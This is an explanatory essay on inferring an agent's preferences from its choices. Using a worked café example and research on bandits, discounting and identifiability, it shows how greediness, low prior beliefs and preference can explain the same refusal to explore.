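# Inferring preferences from behaviour: greediness, low priors and exploration as rival explanations

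## What an observer must infer from a choice

A person eats lunch at the same café every day and has never tried the one that opened across the street. Someone watching her can't tell from this alone why she stays. She may like the first café better, or she may expect the new one to be bad, despite having no evidence. She may also decide one lunch at a time, without considering that a single visit could improve many later lunches.

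Preference inference means working out what an agent wants from what it does. An agent here is anything that makes choices, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists all work on this problem, and all find it difficult because several causes together produce a choice, while the observer sees only the choice.

### The parts that produce a choice

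The first cause of a choice is preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, in which an agent ranks one thing above another. Theorists usually represent the ranking by giving each outcome a number, called utility, or reward in machine learning.

A prior belief is the probability an agent gives to some state of the world before trying an option, and an agent with a low prior expects the option to be bad. The planner is the rule that turns preferences and beliefs into choices, and it need not be rational. Any remaining variation, such as a slip, a whim or a distraction, counts as noise.

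In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman infer an agent's preferences from its actions, using a model that allows for false beliefs, temptation and randomness. In one example, an agent takes a needlessly long route to a vegetarian café. It may be avoiding a doughnut shop because it knows it would give in, it may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that the shop was closed, or it may walk rather randomly. Each explanation implies different preferences. Evans adds in *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015) that even when an agent's beliefs are accurate, its preferences are harder to infer if the observer cannot rule out that some of those beliefs are false.

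Evans and his co-authors, like most people in the field, represent noise with softmax choice, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(α × EU), where EU is the action's expected utility. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and the larger α is, the more reliably it takes the best option. With α = 1, the diner goes to the better of two cafés 73% of the time if they differ by one point of utility, and 88% of the time if they differ by two.

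### Choosing among options the agent does not know

The café is a small bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. The agent chooses repeatedly among options, or "arms", whose average rewards it does not know and can learn only by choosing them. *An exploration of exploitation bias* gives the example of a new student at Princeton who will eat perhaps 200 restaurant meals, and compares this to having 100 presses to divide among ten buttons that pay out at different rates. A sensible player tries every button at least once and gradually moves towards the best. Near the end, the player presses only the favourite, because learning about the other buttons is no longer useful.

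A greedy agent picks the option with the highest expected immediate reward and ignores what it could learn. If a greedy diner expects a new café to be slightly worse than her usual one, she goes to the usual one on Monday, learns nothing about the new one, and has the same reason to go back on Tuesday.

Exploration is choosing an option partly for the information it yields, as when the diner crosses the street to find out what the food is like. The word also covers trying an option through random variation in choice, which programmers sometimes build in. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the "ε-greedy" rule, under which a program usually takes the option that looks best but, with probability ε, picks one of the others at random.

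Deliberate exploration is worthwhile when the value of information is high enough. The value of information is the expected gain in later choices from what a person learns by making the present one. A diner who tries a new café risks one bad lunch, but she may find a better place to eat for as long as she works nearby.

How long that is depends on the horizon, which can mean two things. The actual horizon is the number of choices still to come, and the planning horizon is the number the agent takes into account. On her last day in the job, the diner has an actual horizon of one lunch and nothing to gain from finding out. A colleague who has ten years ahead of him but thinks only about today's lunch has a planning horizon of one, and he behaves the same way.

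### What unlimited data would settle

Econometricians, who develop the statistical methods of economics, ask whether an observer with unlimited data could determine a quantity before they try to estimate it. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) calls a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Two explanations are observationally equivalent if they predict exactly the same data. If two such explanations give a quantity different values, the quantity is not identifiable. Whether it is identifiable therefore depends on the kind of data. For example, a record of someone's lunches and conversations might settle a question that a record of the lunches alone would leave open.

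*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives an example from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a pot of money, and the other, the responder, either accepts the split or refuses it, leaving both with nothing. People often refuse small offers. They may dislike unfair treatment, which is a preference, or they may expect a reputation for toughness to benefit them later, which is a belief. Clifton's model gives each motive a number, and the responder refuses an unfair offer when it is worth less than the sum of the two. A responder with 0.15 for the first motive and 0.05 for the second behaves exactly like one with 0.05 and 0.15, because both refuse any offer below a fifth of the pot.

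The difference matters once everybody knows that the game will not be repeated, because then only the dislike of unfairness counts. The first responder refuses anything below 0.15 and the second anything below 0.05. A proposer who began 90% confident in the reputation explanation will still be 90% confident after any number of observed games, so their best offer is just above 0.05, which the first responder will reject. Clifton treats this as one instance of the general difficulty that many combinations of preferences and decision procedures produce the same behaviour. Theorists had already proved exact results about this difficulty by the time he wrote.

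This problem is easy to confuse with having too little data, but in Clifton's game more data never solves it. More data does help with a diner who picks the old café nine times in ten. She will go there three days running with a probability of 73%, so three days of watching hardly distinguish her from someone who always goes. She would go thirty days running only about 4% of the time, so thirty days of watching would usually tell the two apart.

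When identifiability is weak, the explanations predict different behaviour, but the differences are too small for realistic data to reveal. If one account of the diner implies that she visits the old café 90% of the time and another implies 90.1%, the observer needs about 360,000 lunches, or nearly a thousand years of daily visits, before the gap reaches twice the standard error. Lewbel points out that the usual formulas for the margin of error become unreliable in such cases, so an analyst may not notice how little information the data contain.

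Inference from behaviour is often difficult because choices are close to random. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (2025) simulated choices from a learning model with known settings, and recovered those settings except when the choices were nearly random. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) calculates the effect of inattention when people compare two answers and say which is better. If the judges give a tenth of the attention, an analyst needs about a hundred times as many comparisons to learn which answer they would favour on reflection.

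An observer's model is misspecified when it leaves out how the agent really chooses. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats every departure from the smoker's wishes as random noise can predict the next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the smoker values.

A misspecified model can lead to the wrong conclusion even when identifiability holds. Xing imagines three answers, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. Judges notice some differences more easily than others. In one version, they prefer A to B about 60% of the time, A to C about 60%, and B to C about 88%, so the majority is correct for every pair. The standard statistical model assumes that the judges are equally attentive to every pair. With unlimited data it settles on a single ranking, but that ranking puts B first because B's large majority over C outweighs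 A's narrow majorities over both.

Leaving a feature out of the model does not always do so much damage. *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation* (2024) simulated agents with "stickiness", a tendency to repeat the previous choice, and fitted a model that had no such tendency. The model still recovered the other settings reasonably well. The damage depends on whether the omitted feature can be mistaken for the quantity the observer wants to measure. In the café it can, because a habit of going back looks a lot like a liking for the place.

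### Harmless ambiguity

Some ambiguity about utility does not matter. If the diner assigns the old café a utility of 6 and the new one 4, an observer who writes 60 and 40 describes the same preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any numbers in the same order can represent a ranking of outcomes that are certain.

When options involve risk, fewer changes to an agent's utilities leave its choices the same. An agent offered a certain utility of 6 or a coin toss between 10 and 0 takes the 6, because the toss averages 5. Squaring the utilities keeps them in the same order, but the agent now compares 36 with an average of 50 and takes the toss. The only changes that preserve every choice are multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to all of them, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) proves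 that, in one model of noisy choice, an agent's choice probabilities for every possible pair of options also determine its utilities up to these two changes.

Both changes come with conditions. Under softmax choice, an observer who doubles the utilities must also halve α, or the predicted choices become less noisy. According to *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if the agent cannot affect the number of steps. Otherwise the extra reward gives the agent a reason to take more steps.

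Lewbel shows that an assumption that seems only to set a scale can also be a claim about people. Economists often set the utility of the "outside option", such as eating at home, to zero. This is harmless for a single choice, because only differences in utility affect the decision. In a model of choices over time, it means assuming that eating at home is equally good in every period, which may be false.

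Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *Identification*, give a test that separates the harmless cases from the rest. A feature of a model is identifiable if it is the same in every observationally equivalent version of the model, even when other features differ. In every rescaled version of the diner's utility, she likes the old café better. The explanations at the start of this section differ on this, since in one she would dislike the new café and in the others it might become her favourite.

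### Who meets the problem

Economists estimate utility to predict how people would respond to an untried policy. In an example from Rawat and Rust, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily and has hardly varied the tax, so past data provide little direct evidence about the effect of a cut. A team of economists estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to calculate how buyers would respond to lower car taxes and a higher petrol tax. If the team had mixed up buyers' preferences and expectations, its prediction could have been wrong too.

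Psychologists fit models of learning to choices in simple games. In the standard two-option model, described in *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* (2024), a player holds an expected reward for each option. After each outcome, the player moves the expectation for the chosen option part of the way towards the reward received and leaves the other unchanged. So a player who never picks an option never revises a low opinion of it. Different processes can also produce the same choices. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that working memory and slower learning from reward lead to the same best policy (a policy specifies how likely an agent is to take each action in each situation). Researchers who look only at choices therefore struggle to tell the two apart.

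People who build systems that learn from human behaviour face the problem at the largest scale. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a family of machine-learning methods, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe how IRL was applied to 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers want from a route, which improved the recommendations by 16 to 24%. Developers of language models train them on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Xing observes that when the judges split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that is hard to spot.

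### Assuming the beliefs and the planner

Revealed-preference reasoning is one way to avoid the difficulty. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. In the simplest version, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y for an agent if the agent picks X from some set that also contains Y. By that rule, the diner's choice of the old café is enough to establish that the diner considers it at least as good as the new one.

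Some economists defend this as purely a description of behaviour. On their reading, a preference summarises a pattern of choices and makes no claim about the diner's mind, so it cannot be wrong about it. But then we cannot use the summary to predict how she would respond if a friend told her that the food across the street is excellent.

Hausman (2011), in *Revealed-Preference Theory*, argues that the preferences in economists' models are subjective states that determine choices only together with beliefs. This seems right, at least for options that the agent has not tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts picking one of two sweets, which may express a liking directly, with choosing a course of higher education, which depends on what one thinks it will lead to. Choosing an unfamiliar café is more like choosing the course, because it depends on what the agent expects to find there.

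If preferences are states of mind, an observer can infer them from choices only by assuming what the agent believes and how it plans. *What are biases anyway* describes this assumption as full rationality. Economists who model choices over time often add rational expectations, the assumption that the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption. In the café example, the observer would have to assume that the diner knows how likely food she has never tasted is to be good. Only her tastes could then explain why she stays on her side of the street.

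## One refusal, three explanations: a worked example

An observer who doesn't take the diner's beliefs and planning for granted has to consider all three explanations of why she never crosses the street. With some numbers, we can work out how much we learn about each from her refusal.

Suppose that lunch at the old café is always worth s = 0.6 to her. The new café serves fish. Every lunch there is worth v to her if the cook is good and 0 if the cook is bad. She believes that the cook is good with probability q, and she would know for certain after a single visit. She has N lunches left before she changes jobs.

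The preference here is v and the prior belief is q, and the observer can see neither of them.

### When a first visit pays

If she never tries the new café, her N lunches are worth sN in total. Suppose that she tries it today instead, and that v is larger than s. With probability q the cook is good, and she eats there from then on, for a total of vN. With probability 1 − q the cook is bad, so she gets nothing today and returns to the old café for the other N − 1 lunches, which are worth s(N − 1). On average, trying is worth

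qvN + (1 − q)s(N − 1).

A forward-looking diner tries the new café if this is more than sN. Rearranging gives the rule

q[vN − s(N − 1)] > s.

The rule compares an expected loss today with an expected gain later. If she goes today, she loses s − qv on average, because she gives up a lunch worth s for one with an expected worth of qv. With probability q, she then gains v − s at each of the N − 1 later lunches. The value of information is therefore q(N − 1)(v − s), and she should go when it exceeds the expected loss.

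If v is no larger than s, the information is worthless to her because even a good cook would not change where she eats, so she stays. Each day of delay leaves fewer lunches at which to benefit, so she has no reason to put off a visit that is worth making. For the same reason, a visit that isn't worth making today won't be worth making tomorrow.

A greedy diner considers only today's lunch, so she goes if qv > s. This is the forward-looking rule with N = 1.

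With ten lunches left and v = 1, the forward-looking diner goes if q is above 0.6/4.6, or about 0.13, while the greedy diner goes only if q is above 0.6. If q is between those two figures, whether the diner goes depends only on whether she plans ahead.

### Four diners

Four diners each have ten lunches left. The explorer plans ahead, gives the cook a 40% chance of being good and would value good fish at 1. The other three each differ from her in one respect. The greedy diner doesn't plan ahead, the pessimist gives the cook a 10% chance, and the lukewarm diner would value good fish at 0.5.

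| Diner | Lunches considered | q | v | Worth of staying | Worth of trying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | stays |
| Pessimist | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 6.00 | 5.86 | stays |
| Lukewarm | 10 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 6.00 | 5.60 | stays |
| Explorer | 10 | 0.4 | 1 | 6.00 | 7.24 | tries |

The right advice depends on which of these women the observer is watching. By her own beliefs and tastes, the greedy diner loses 1.24 on average, about the value of two lunches at the old café, by ignoring the rest of her time in the job. The pessimist is choosing correctly given her beliefs, but she may be wrong about the cook, and if so a good review would help her. The lukewarm diner is already eating in the right place. An adviser who took all three refusals as a dislike of fish would leave the greedy diner and the pessimist at the old café.

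The greedy diner and the pessimist can also make lasting mistakes. *Greedy Strategies* warns that a few unlucky early tries can put a greedy agent off the best option permanently. These two can miss the best option without any bad luck, because they never try the fish.

### What the observer learns

Evans and colleagues describe preference inference as inverse planning. The observer starts with a model of how preferences lead to choices and works backwards from choices to preferences. The calculation is short here because there are only four possible diners.

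Suppose the observer thinks all four diners are equally likely at first, and that each diner does the opposite of what she intends 5% of the time. The greedy diner, the pessimist and the lukewarm diner then each refuse with probability 0.95, and the explorer refuses with probability 0.05. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of what the observer saw, then rescales the results to add up to 1. After one refusal, those three each have a probability of 0.95/2.90, or about 0.33, and the explorer has 0.05/2.90, or about 0.02.

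So the refusal is strong evidence that the diner is not the explorer, but only weak evidence about her taste. The observer began 75% sure that she would prefer well-cooked fish to her usual lunch, because three of the four types would. After the refusal, the observer is 67% sure.

A second observer assumes that everyone plans ahead and gives the cook a 40% chance. These assumptions leave only the lukewarm diner and the explorer as explanations. The observer starts out 50% sure that the diner would prefer the fish and, after the same refusal, is only 5% sure. Nearly all of this observer's confidence that the diner would not prefer the fish comes from the assumptions.

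### Why repetition does not help

Suppose the diner's employer sends her to a new town every two weeks. Each town has a branch of her usual café and an unfamiliar fish restaurant. She arrives each time with ten lunches to eat and the same beliefs as before. The observer records only her first lunch in each town.

After two refusals, the explorer's probability has dropped to about 0.001, and the greedy diner, the pessimist and the lukewarm diner have almost exactly a third each. After twenty refusals they still have a third each. An occasional slip doesn't favour any of the three, because a record of r refusals and t visits has probability 0.95^r × 0.05^t under each of them. They are observationally equivalent for this kind of data, so the odds between them stay where they started, as in Clifton's ultimatum game.

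The second observer grows more confident with every town, and after two refusals gives only a 0.3% chance that the diner would prefer the fish. The observer who allows for all four types still gives about 67%.

Watching all ten lunches in one town doesn't help much either. As the days run out, a first visit becomes less attractive to the pessimist and stays just as unattractive to the greedy diner and the lukewarm diner, so all three keep refusing. With two lunches left, even an explorer who hadn't gone yet would stay away, so a refusal that late is no evidence against the diner being an explorer. We learn more only if the diner enters the new café by mistake, because what she does next depends on what she found there. At a 5% error rate, that happens in about 40% of ten-lunch stays.

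The exact tie depends on every diner having the same error rate. Under softmax choice, people err more often when the options are closer in value. The greedy diner values trying the fish 0.20 less than staying, the pessimist 0.14 less and the lukewarm diner 0.40 less. If α is 10 and the diners ignore their own future errors, they refuse 88%, 80% and 98% of the time, so an observer who visited enough towns could tell these particular diners apart.

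But that would not settle which explanation is right. A pessimist with q = 0.087 and a lukewarm diner with q = 0.8 also fall short by 0.20, and both refuse 88% of the time, as the greedy diner does. Unless the observer already knows the diner's beliefs, the refusal rate again fits all three explanations.

### What a refusal says about taste

Real diners don't come in four types, and an observer might prefer to ask which values of v fit the refusal. Setting slips aside, the forward-looking rule can be turned round to give an upper limit:

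v ≤ s + s(1 − q)/(qN).

For a diner who plans over ten lunches and gives the cook a 40% chance (q = 0.4), the limit is 0.69. If she gives the cook a 10% chance, it rises to 1.14. For a greedy diner with q = 0.4, N is 1 and the limit is 1.5, which is 2.5 times what the usual lunch is worth.

Even the lowest of these limits is above 0.6. Suppose a diner plans ahead, thinks there is a 40% chance that the cook is good, and values good fish at 0.65. She would be slightly happier at the new café if the cook were good, but she stays away because the likely gain is too small to justify risking a bad lunch.

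### The same problem with chocolate and champagne

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (2016), an online textbook by Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and Filan, works through a similar problem in code that readers can run. An agent chooses repeatedly between two arms. One always gives chocolate, and the other gives either champagne every time or nothing every time. The agent thinks there is a 30% chance that the second arm is the champagne kind. It takes the chocolate on its first turn, and the observer must infer how much it likes chocolate.

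Here the unknown preference is for the familiar option, the reverse of the café problem. The observer knows that champagne is worth 20 to the agent and getting nothing is worth 0, and also knows about the 30%. Chocolate could be worth 25 or any whole number from 0 to 19, and all 21 values are equally likely.

The textbook compares two observers of the same choice. One assumes that the agent plans optimally over all the remaining turns. The other also allows for short-sighted agents, which plan as if only a few turns were left, and gives a 40% chance to an agent that looks at a single turn. As the number of turns grows from two towards ten, the first observer infers an increasingly high value for chocolate, since only someone very fond of it would pass up so many chances of champagne. The second can attribute the refusal to short-sightedness, so it needs to revise its estimate less.

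Under the café rule, the gap between the two observers' estimates is much larger with ten turns than with two. Before seeing any choice, both observers expect chocolate to be worth about 10.2. If the agent has two turns and takes the chocolate first, the observer who assumes optimal planning raises this to about 15.5, and the other observer to about 14.6. With ten turns, the estimates are about 19.8 and 15.0, so after one choice the first observer thinks the agent likes chocolate about as much as champagne.

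According to the textbook, an agent may fail to explore because it is greedy or because it has a low prior on the unknown option. But in this example the observer knows the prior, so only greediness or a liking for chocolate could explain the refusal. If the observer had to guess the prior too, the inference would be even weaker. For example, with ten turns to go, an optimal planner that values chocolate at only 10 would still refuse the gamble if it put the chance of champagne below 9%.

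In principle, the observer can consider all of these possibilities together. The textbook describes an agent by its utilities, its prior belief, its level of noise, how steeply it discounts the future, whether it foresees its own changes of mind and how many steps ahead it looks. The observer gives every combination a starting probability and multiplies it by the probability of each observed choice, given what the agent believed at the time. This is the same update used for the four diners, with many more candidates. It keeps the observer from ruling out an explanation too early, but it can't distinguish between combinations that predict the same choices.

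### More explanations for the same refusal

Discounting is another possible explanation. In a different example from the textbook, someone chooses a ski resort every year for ten years. The textbook offers three resorts, but suppose that only Tahoe and Chile are open. Tahoe is worth 1. Chile has a 10% chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worth 0. If all ten years count equally, trying Chile first is worth 13.1 on average, against 10 for always going to Tahoe. The textbook also considers a skier who gives each year half the weight of the year before. For her, the ten years together count for about as much as two, so trying Chile is worth about 1.9 and staying with Tahoe about 2.0. She therefore goes to Tahoe, even though she looks ten years ahead, has the same beliefs as the patient skier and would enjoy a good Chile just as much.

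The same discounting would keep the explorer at her old café. If she gave each lunch half the weight of the one before, trying the fish would be worth about 1.16 to her and staying would be worth about 1.20. Someone watching from across the street could not tell her apart from the greedy diner.

*Poker example* considers a card player, Alice, whose play does little to distinguish four combinations of belief and motive. It concludes that a more realistic version of the problem would not clearly be easier. Letting Alice raise the stakes would give the observer another action to learn from, but the observer would also have to consider more theories about how she expects her opponent to react, and more possible motives, such as a dislike of risk.

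The café example has the same difficulty. If a soup van parks outside the office, the observer can watch the diner make a new choice, but also has to guess what she expects of the soup and how much she likes it. A much longer stay in the job, for example, would be a more useful change because it would affect the greedy diner, the pessimist and the lukewarm diner differently.

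## Greedy and short-sighted planning

If the diner had fourteen lunches in each town instead of ten, the pessimist would cross the street, but the greedy diner and the lukewarm diner would go on refusing however long they stayed. A refusal on a long stay is therefore evidence against pessimism, but the observer still can't tell whether the diner dislikes the fish or fails to plan ahead. A diner can also fail to plan ahead in several ways, most of which look the same to the observer.

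### Ways to undervalue a first visit

The explorer expects a first visit to the fish restaurant to leave her 0.2 worse off today and, on average, 0.16 better off at every later lunch. Whether a diner with the same tastes and beliefs goes depends on how many of those later gains she counts and how much weight she gives them.

The greedy diner counts none of the gains from later lunches. A diner who considers only today's lunch and tomorrow's counts a single gain of 0.16, which is less than the cost. Considering one more lunch would be enough to change her mind. A diner who halves the weight of each successive lunch also counts later gains totalling about 0.16, so she behaves differently from the two-lunch planner only when something large is several days away. The two-lunch planner ignores a treat worth 10 in four days' time, while the discounter values it at about 0.6 today.

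Another diner considers all ten lunches but doesn't account for what she will learn from them. She treats her current opinion of the fish as final, compares ten lunches worth 0.4 with ten worth 0.6, and stays where she is. In the café example she behaves exactly like the greedy diner, because today's choice affects tomorrow only by changing what she knows.

To tell these two apart, the observer needs to see a choice whose later benefits the diner already knows. Suppose the old café sells a loyalty card that makes today's lunch worth 0.2 less and every later lunch worth 0.16 more. The card brings the same immediate loss and the same average later gains as trying the fish, but the diner has nothing to learn from it. The diner who ignores learning buys the card, and the greedy diner doesn't.

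### Plans that change

Discounting can also make people abandon their own plans. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion, so a person never changes her mind about two future rewards just because they have come closer. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d days away has a weight of 1/(1 + kd), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. With k = 1, the $110 counts as only 55 when it is a day away, while $100 now counts as 100. A month earlier, the $110 counts as about 3.4 and the $100 as about 3.2, so she prefers the $110 then and switches to the $100 on day 30.

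Such a person acts differently depending on whether she foresees the switch. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1 now, exercising has a reward of −16 one step later, and the benefit is worth 30 one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start. Once she has joined, exercising counts as the full −16 and the benefit as 15, so going home looks better.

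A naive agent doesn't foresee this, so it buys the membership and never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and doesn't join. Skalse and Abate also define a resolute agent, which sticks to its original plan and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discounting. An observer who saw only the sophisticated agent might conclude that it had no interest in getting fit.

Suppose the explorer in the café example discounts hyperbolically with k = 2. Her later gains then add up to 0.18, and she stays at the old café today. Going tomorrow still appeals to her, because the loss would be 0.07 and the gains 0.13, both discounted to today. If she is naive, she plans on each of the first six days to go the next day, and she drops the idea when four lunches are left. A longer stay wouldn't help, because going tomorrow would always look better to her than going today.

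If she is sophisticated, she knows that she would put the visit off again, so she would give up as much as 0.06 today to have a booking for tomorrow that she couldn't cancel. On a stay of thirteen lunches, she would go on the first day because she knows that otherwise she would never go.

None of the diners in the table tries the fish on a ten-lunch stay, though all of them share the explorer's tastes and beliefs.

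| Planner | Later gains from the fish, as counted today | Buys the card | Pays for a binding booking | Tries the fish if the stay is long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | no | no | no |
| Considers two lunches | 0.16 | no | no | no |
| Halves the weight each day | 0.16 | no | no | no |
| Ignores learning | 0 | yes | no | no |
| Hyperbolic and naive | 0.18 | no | no | no |
| Hyperbolic and sophisticated | 0.18 | no | yes | yes |

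### Inferring temptation from a route

Evans and colleagues wrote a program to infer this kind of planning together with preferences. They describe an agent much as the online textbook does, by its utilities, prior belief, discounting type (none, naive or sophisticated), discount rate k and noise level α, and the program updates the probability of every combination of these values in the same way.

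The routes run through a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each place gives some utility on arrival and some a step later, so the program can represent food that is especially tempting close up. Alice, who is naive, sets out on the shortest path to the vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid the doughnuts. If that route did not exist, Beth would either go straight to the nearer doughnut shop or, if she liked the café enough, walk past the doughnuts knowing that she could resist.

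The program concludes from Alice's path that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must like the café more than the doughnuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she stopped for doughnuts on the way.

The researchers then asked people to explain the same routes. In Experiment 1, 120 subjects learned that the agent knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the vegetarian café. They rated four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. Subjects gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice gave in to temptation and that Beth avoided it, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or liking a long walk.

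Experiment 2 left out the background information, so subjects had seen no earlier trips and didn't know whether the agent's beliefs were accurate. In their own words, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's. Explanations based on false beliefs or preference now did better than those based on temptation. Some subjects suggested that Alice didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop, or liked the farther one more. Others thought that Beth had set out for the noodle shop and found it closed. The program and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations for each route.

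Temptation is a weaker explanation here because it fits the route only if the utilities lie in a narrow band, while a false belief fits under many more combinations. Suppose a false belief would produce the route under half of all possible utilities, and temptation under a twentieth. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should then favour the false belief by ten to one. A single trip is therefore a poor way to detect temptation, even if temptation is common. The subjects in Experiment 1 could recognise it because they already knew a good deal about the agent's tastes and beliefs.

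In Experiment 3, 50 subjects saw one agent make three trips, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the vegetarian café. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and this probability rose when the program treated very erratic behaviour as less likely. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café trip to noise.

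Fifty-four percent (±7) of the subjects chose the café. Evans and colleagues call this a majority, but the interval runs from 47% to 61%, which includes an even split. The interval may also be too narrow, since the usual 95% interval for 50 subjects would be about ±14 points if each gave one answer. The result still counts against the rule that people prefer whatever they choose most often, because subjects who followed that rule would have picked the doughnut shop.

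None of the experiments can show that an inference was correct, because the agents were drawings on a map with no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with human judgements, and they list finding a better standard as a priority for further work.

### Why a greedy habit can last

Even a greedy person who tries every option once can permanently settle on the wrong one. Suppose a diner enjoys her lunch on 60% of days at one café and on 50% of days at another. She visits each once, then always goes wherever her average has been better. There is a 20% chance that she dislikes her first lunch at the better café and enjoys her first lunch at the other. Her average for the better café is then 0, while her average for the other always stays above 0 because it includes one good lunch, so she never goes back to the better one. *Greedy Algorithm for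 Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes this as the classic failure of greedy choice.

An observer who sees only where she eats can't solve this problem by watching for longer. Suppose the observer starts with no idea which café suits her better, and then sees her go to the same one every day for ten years. If she is greedy in this way, she has at least a 20% chance of getting stuck at the worse café, so the observer can be at most 80% sure that she enjoys her regular café more.

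When the two cafés are similar in quality, extra trial visits only slowly reduce the risk that she abandons the better one. If she starts with 25 visits to each, the chance that the better one disappoints her every time is about one in nine billion, but she can abandon it for good even if it looks only slightly worse than the other. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two options are close enough in quality, the probability that a greedy chooser never returns to the better one is at least some constant divided by √n, where n is the number of initial tries of each. Four times as many tries only halve that minimum. She loses little at each lunch when the cafés are so similar, but the losses keep adding up.

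Banihashem and colleagues model online reviews. Customers arrive one after another, read every earlier review and buy the product with the better average. This is mathematically the same as one greedy diner who remembers every lunch, so a product's popularity doesn't prove its quality, just as the diner's habit doesn't prove her taste. They also show that pessimistic customers, who judge an option more harshly when they have little information about it, face much the same minimum risk. Even a small share of optimists, who give little-known options the benefit of the doubt, greatly reduces the loss.

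Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice succeeds in the long run when the chooser can learn that any inferior option is inferior just by experiencing that option. For example, if the diner knew that her two rates of enjoyment added up to 110%, she could learn from enough lunches at the 50% café that the other one was better.

Where this condition doesn't hold, there is what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, a possible world in which her usual café is the best and gives her exactly the lunches she has been getting. She can't learn from eating there that she isn't in that world. They prove that greedy choice then has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. Greedy choice can do better when circumstances vary so much from day to day that it leads her to try many options, but this doesn't help a diner who eats at the same place whatever the weather.

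### What choices reveal about discounting

Steep discounting can be mistaken for greed, so it would help to measure how much weight an agent gives to the future. Economists usually try to do this with softmax models of repeated choice. In these models, the log odds of choosing A over B equal the difference in utility today, plus the discount factor (the weight of the next period relative to this one) times the difference in the value the agent expects afterwards. An observer can estimate the odds, but still has to work out how much of them comes from tastes today and how much from concern for the future.

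Choices alone don't show how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its preferences and how much from short-sighted planning. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from the known result that, for any discount factor, some set of utilities fits the choices exactly. This includes a discount factor of zero, so a greedy agent with suitable preferences can match the whole record. A more general impossibility proof also uses a greedy planner. Many researchers assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

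A common remedy is to look for something that changes an agent's future prospects without changing today's utility. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of prescription drug insurance under Medicare, the US public health programme. Once their spending for the year had passed $275, patients paid 25% of their drug costs, except between $2,510 and $5,726, where they paid all of them. A patient who ignored the future would cut back only on reaching $2,510, whereas one who looked ahead would cut back sooner if they were close to that figure late in the year.

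Abbring and Daljord prove that evidence of this kind generally narrows the discount factor to a finite list of values, if one sets aside values very close to 1. Many economists had supposed that it identified a single value. In one of the paper's examples, the same choices fit discount factors of both 0.34 and 0.95, so the agent may care very little about the next period or almost as much as about this one. An agent that cares little about the future can respond to a big change in its prospects just as an agent that cares a lot responds to a small one. The discount factor also affects the size of the change, because an agent's prospects include everything that comes later. In some problems, such as deciding when to stop doing something for good, the list shrinks to a single value.

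Present bias adds another unknown. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies sophisticated agents with a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, which has an ordinary discount factor δ for each period of delay and an extra factor β for everything that isn't immediate. The next period has a weight of βδ and the one after that βδ². If β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9, these weights are 0.72 and 0.65. Swapping the two values gives 0.72 and 0.58, so the difference appears only from the second period on.

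With two suitable pieces of evidence about the future, an observer can usually identify both β and δ in principle, but realistic amounts of data give a good estimate of their product βδ and poor estimates of each separately. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for changes of mind, or for people who choose to restrict their later choices, as the sophisticated diner does with her booking. Their method doesn't readily extend to naive agents, who see no need for such restrictions.

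Both papers also assume rational expectations, which is reasonable for a patient who knows the insurance rules. But a diner who expects little from the fish will respond weakly to a longer stay even if she cares a lot about the future.

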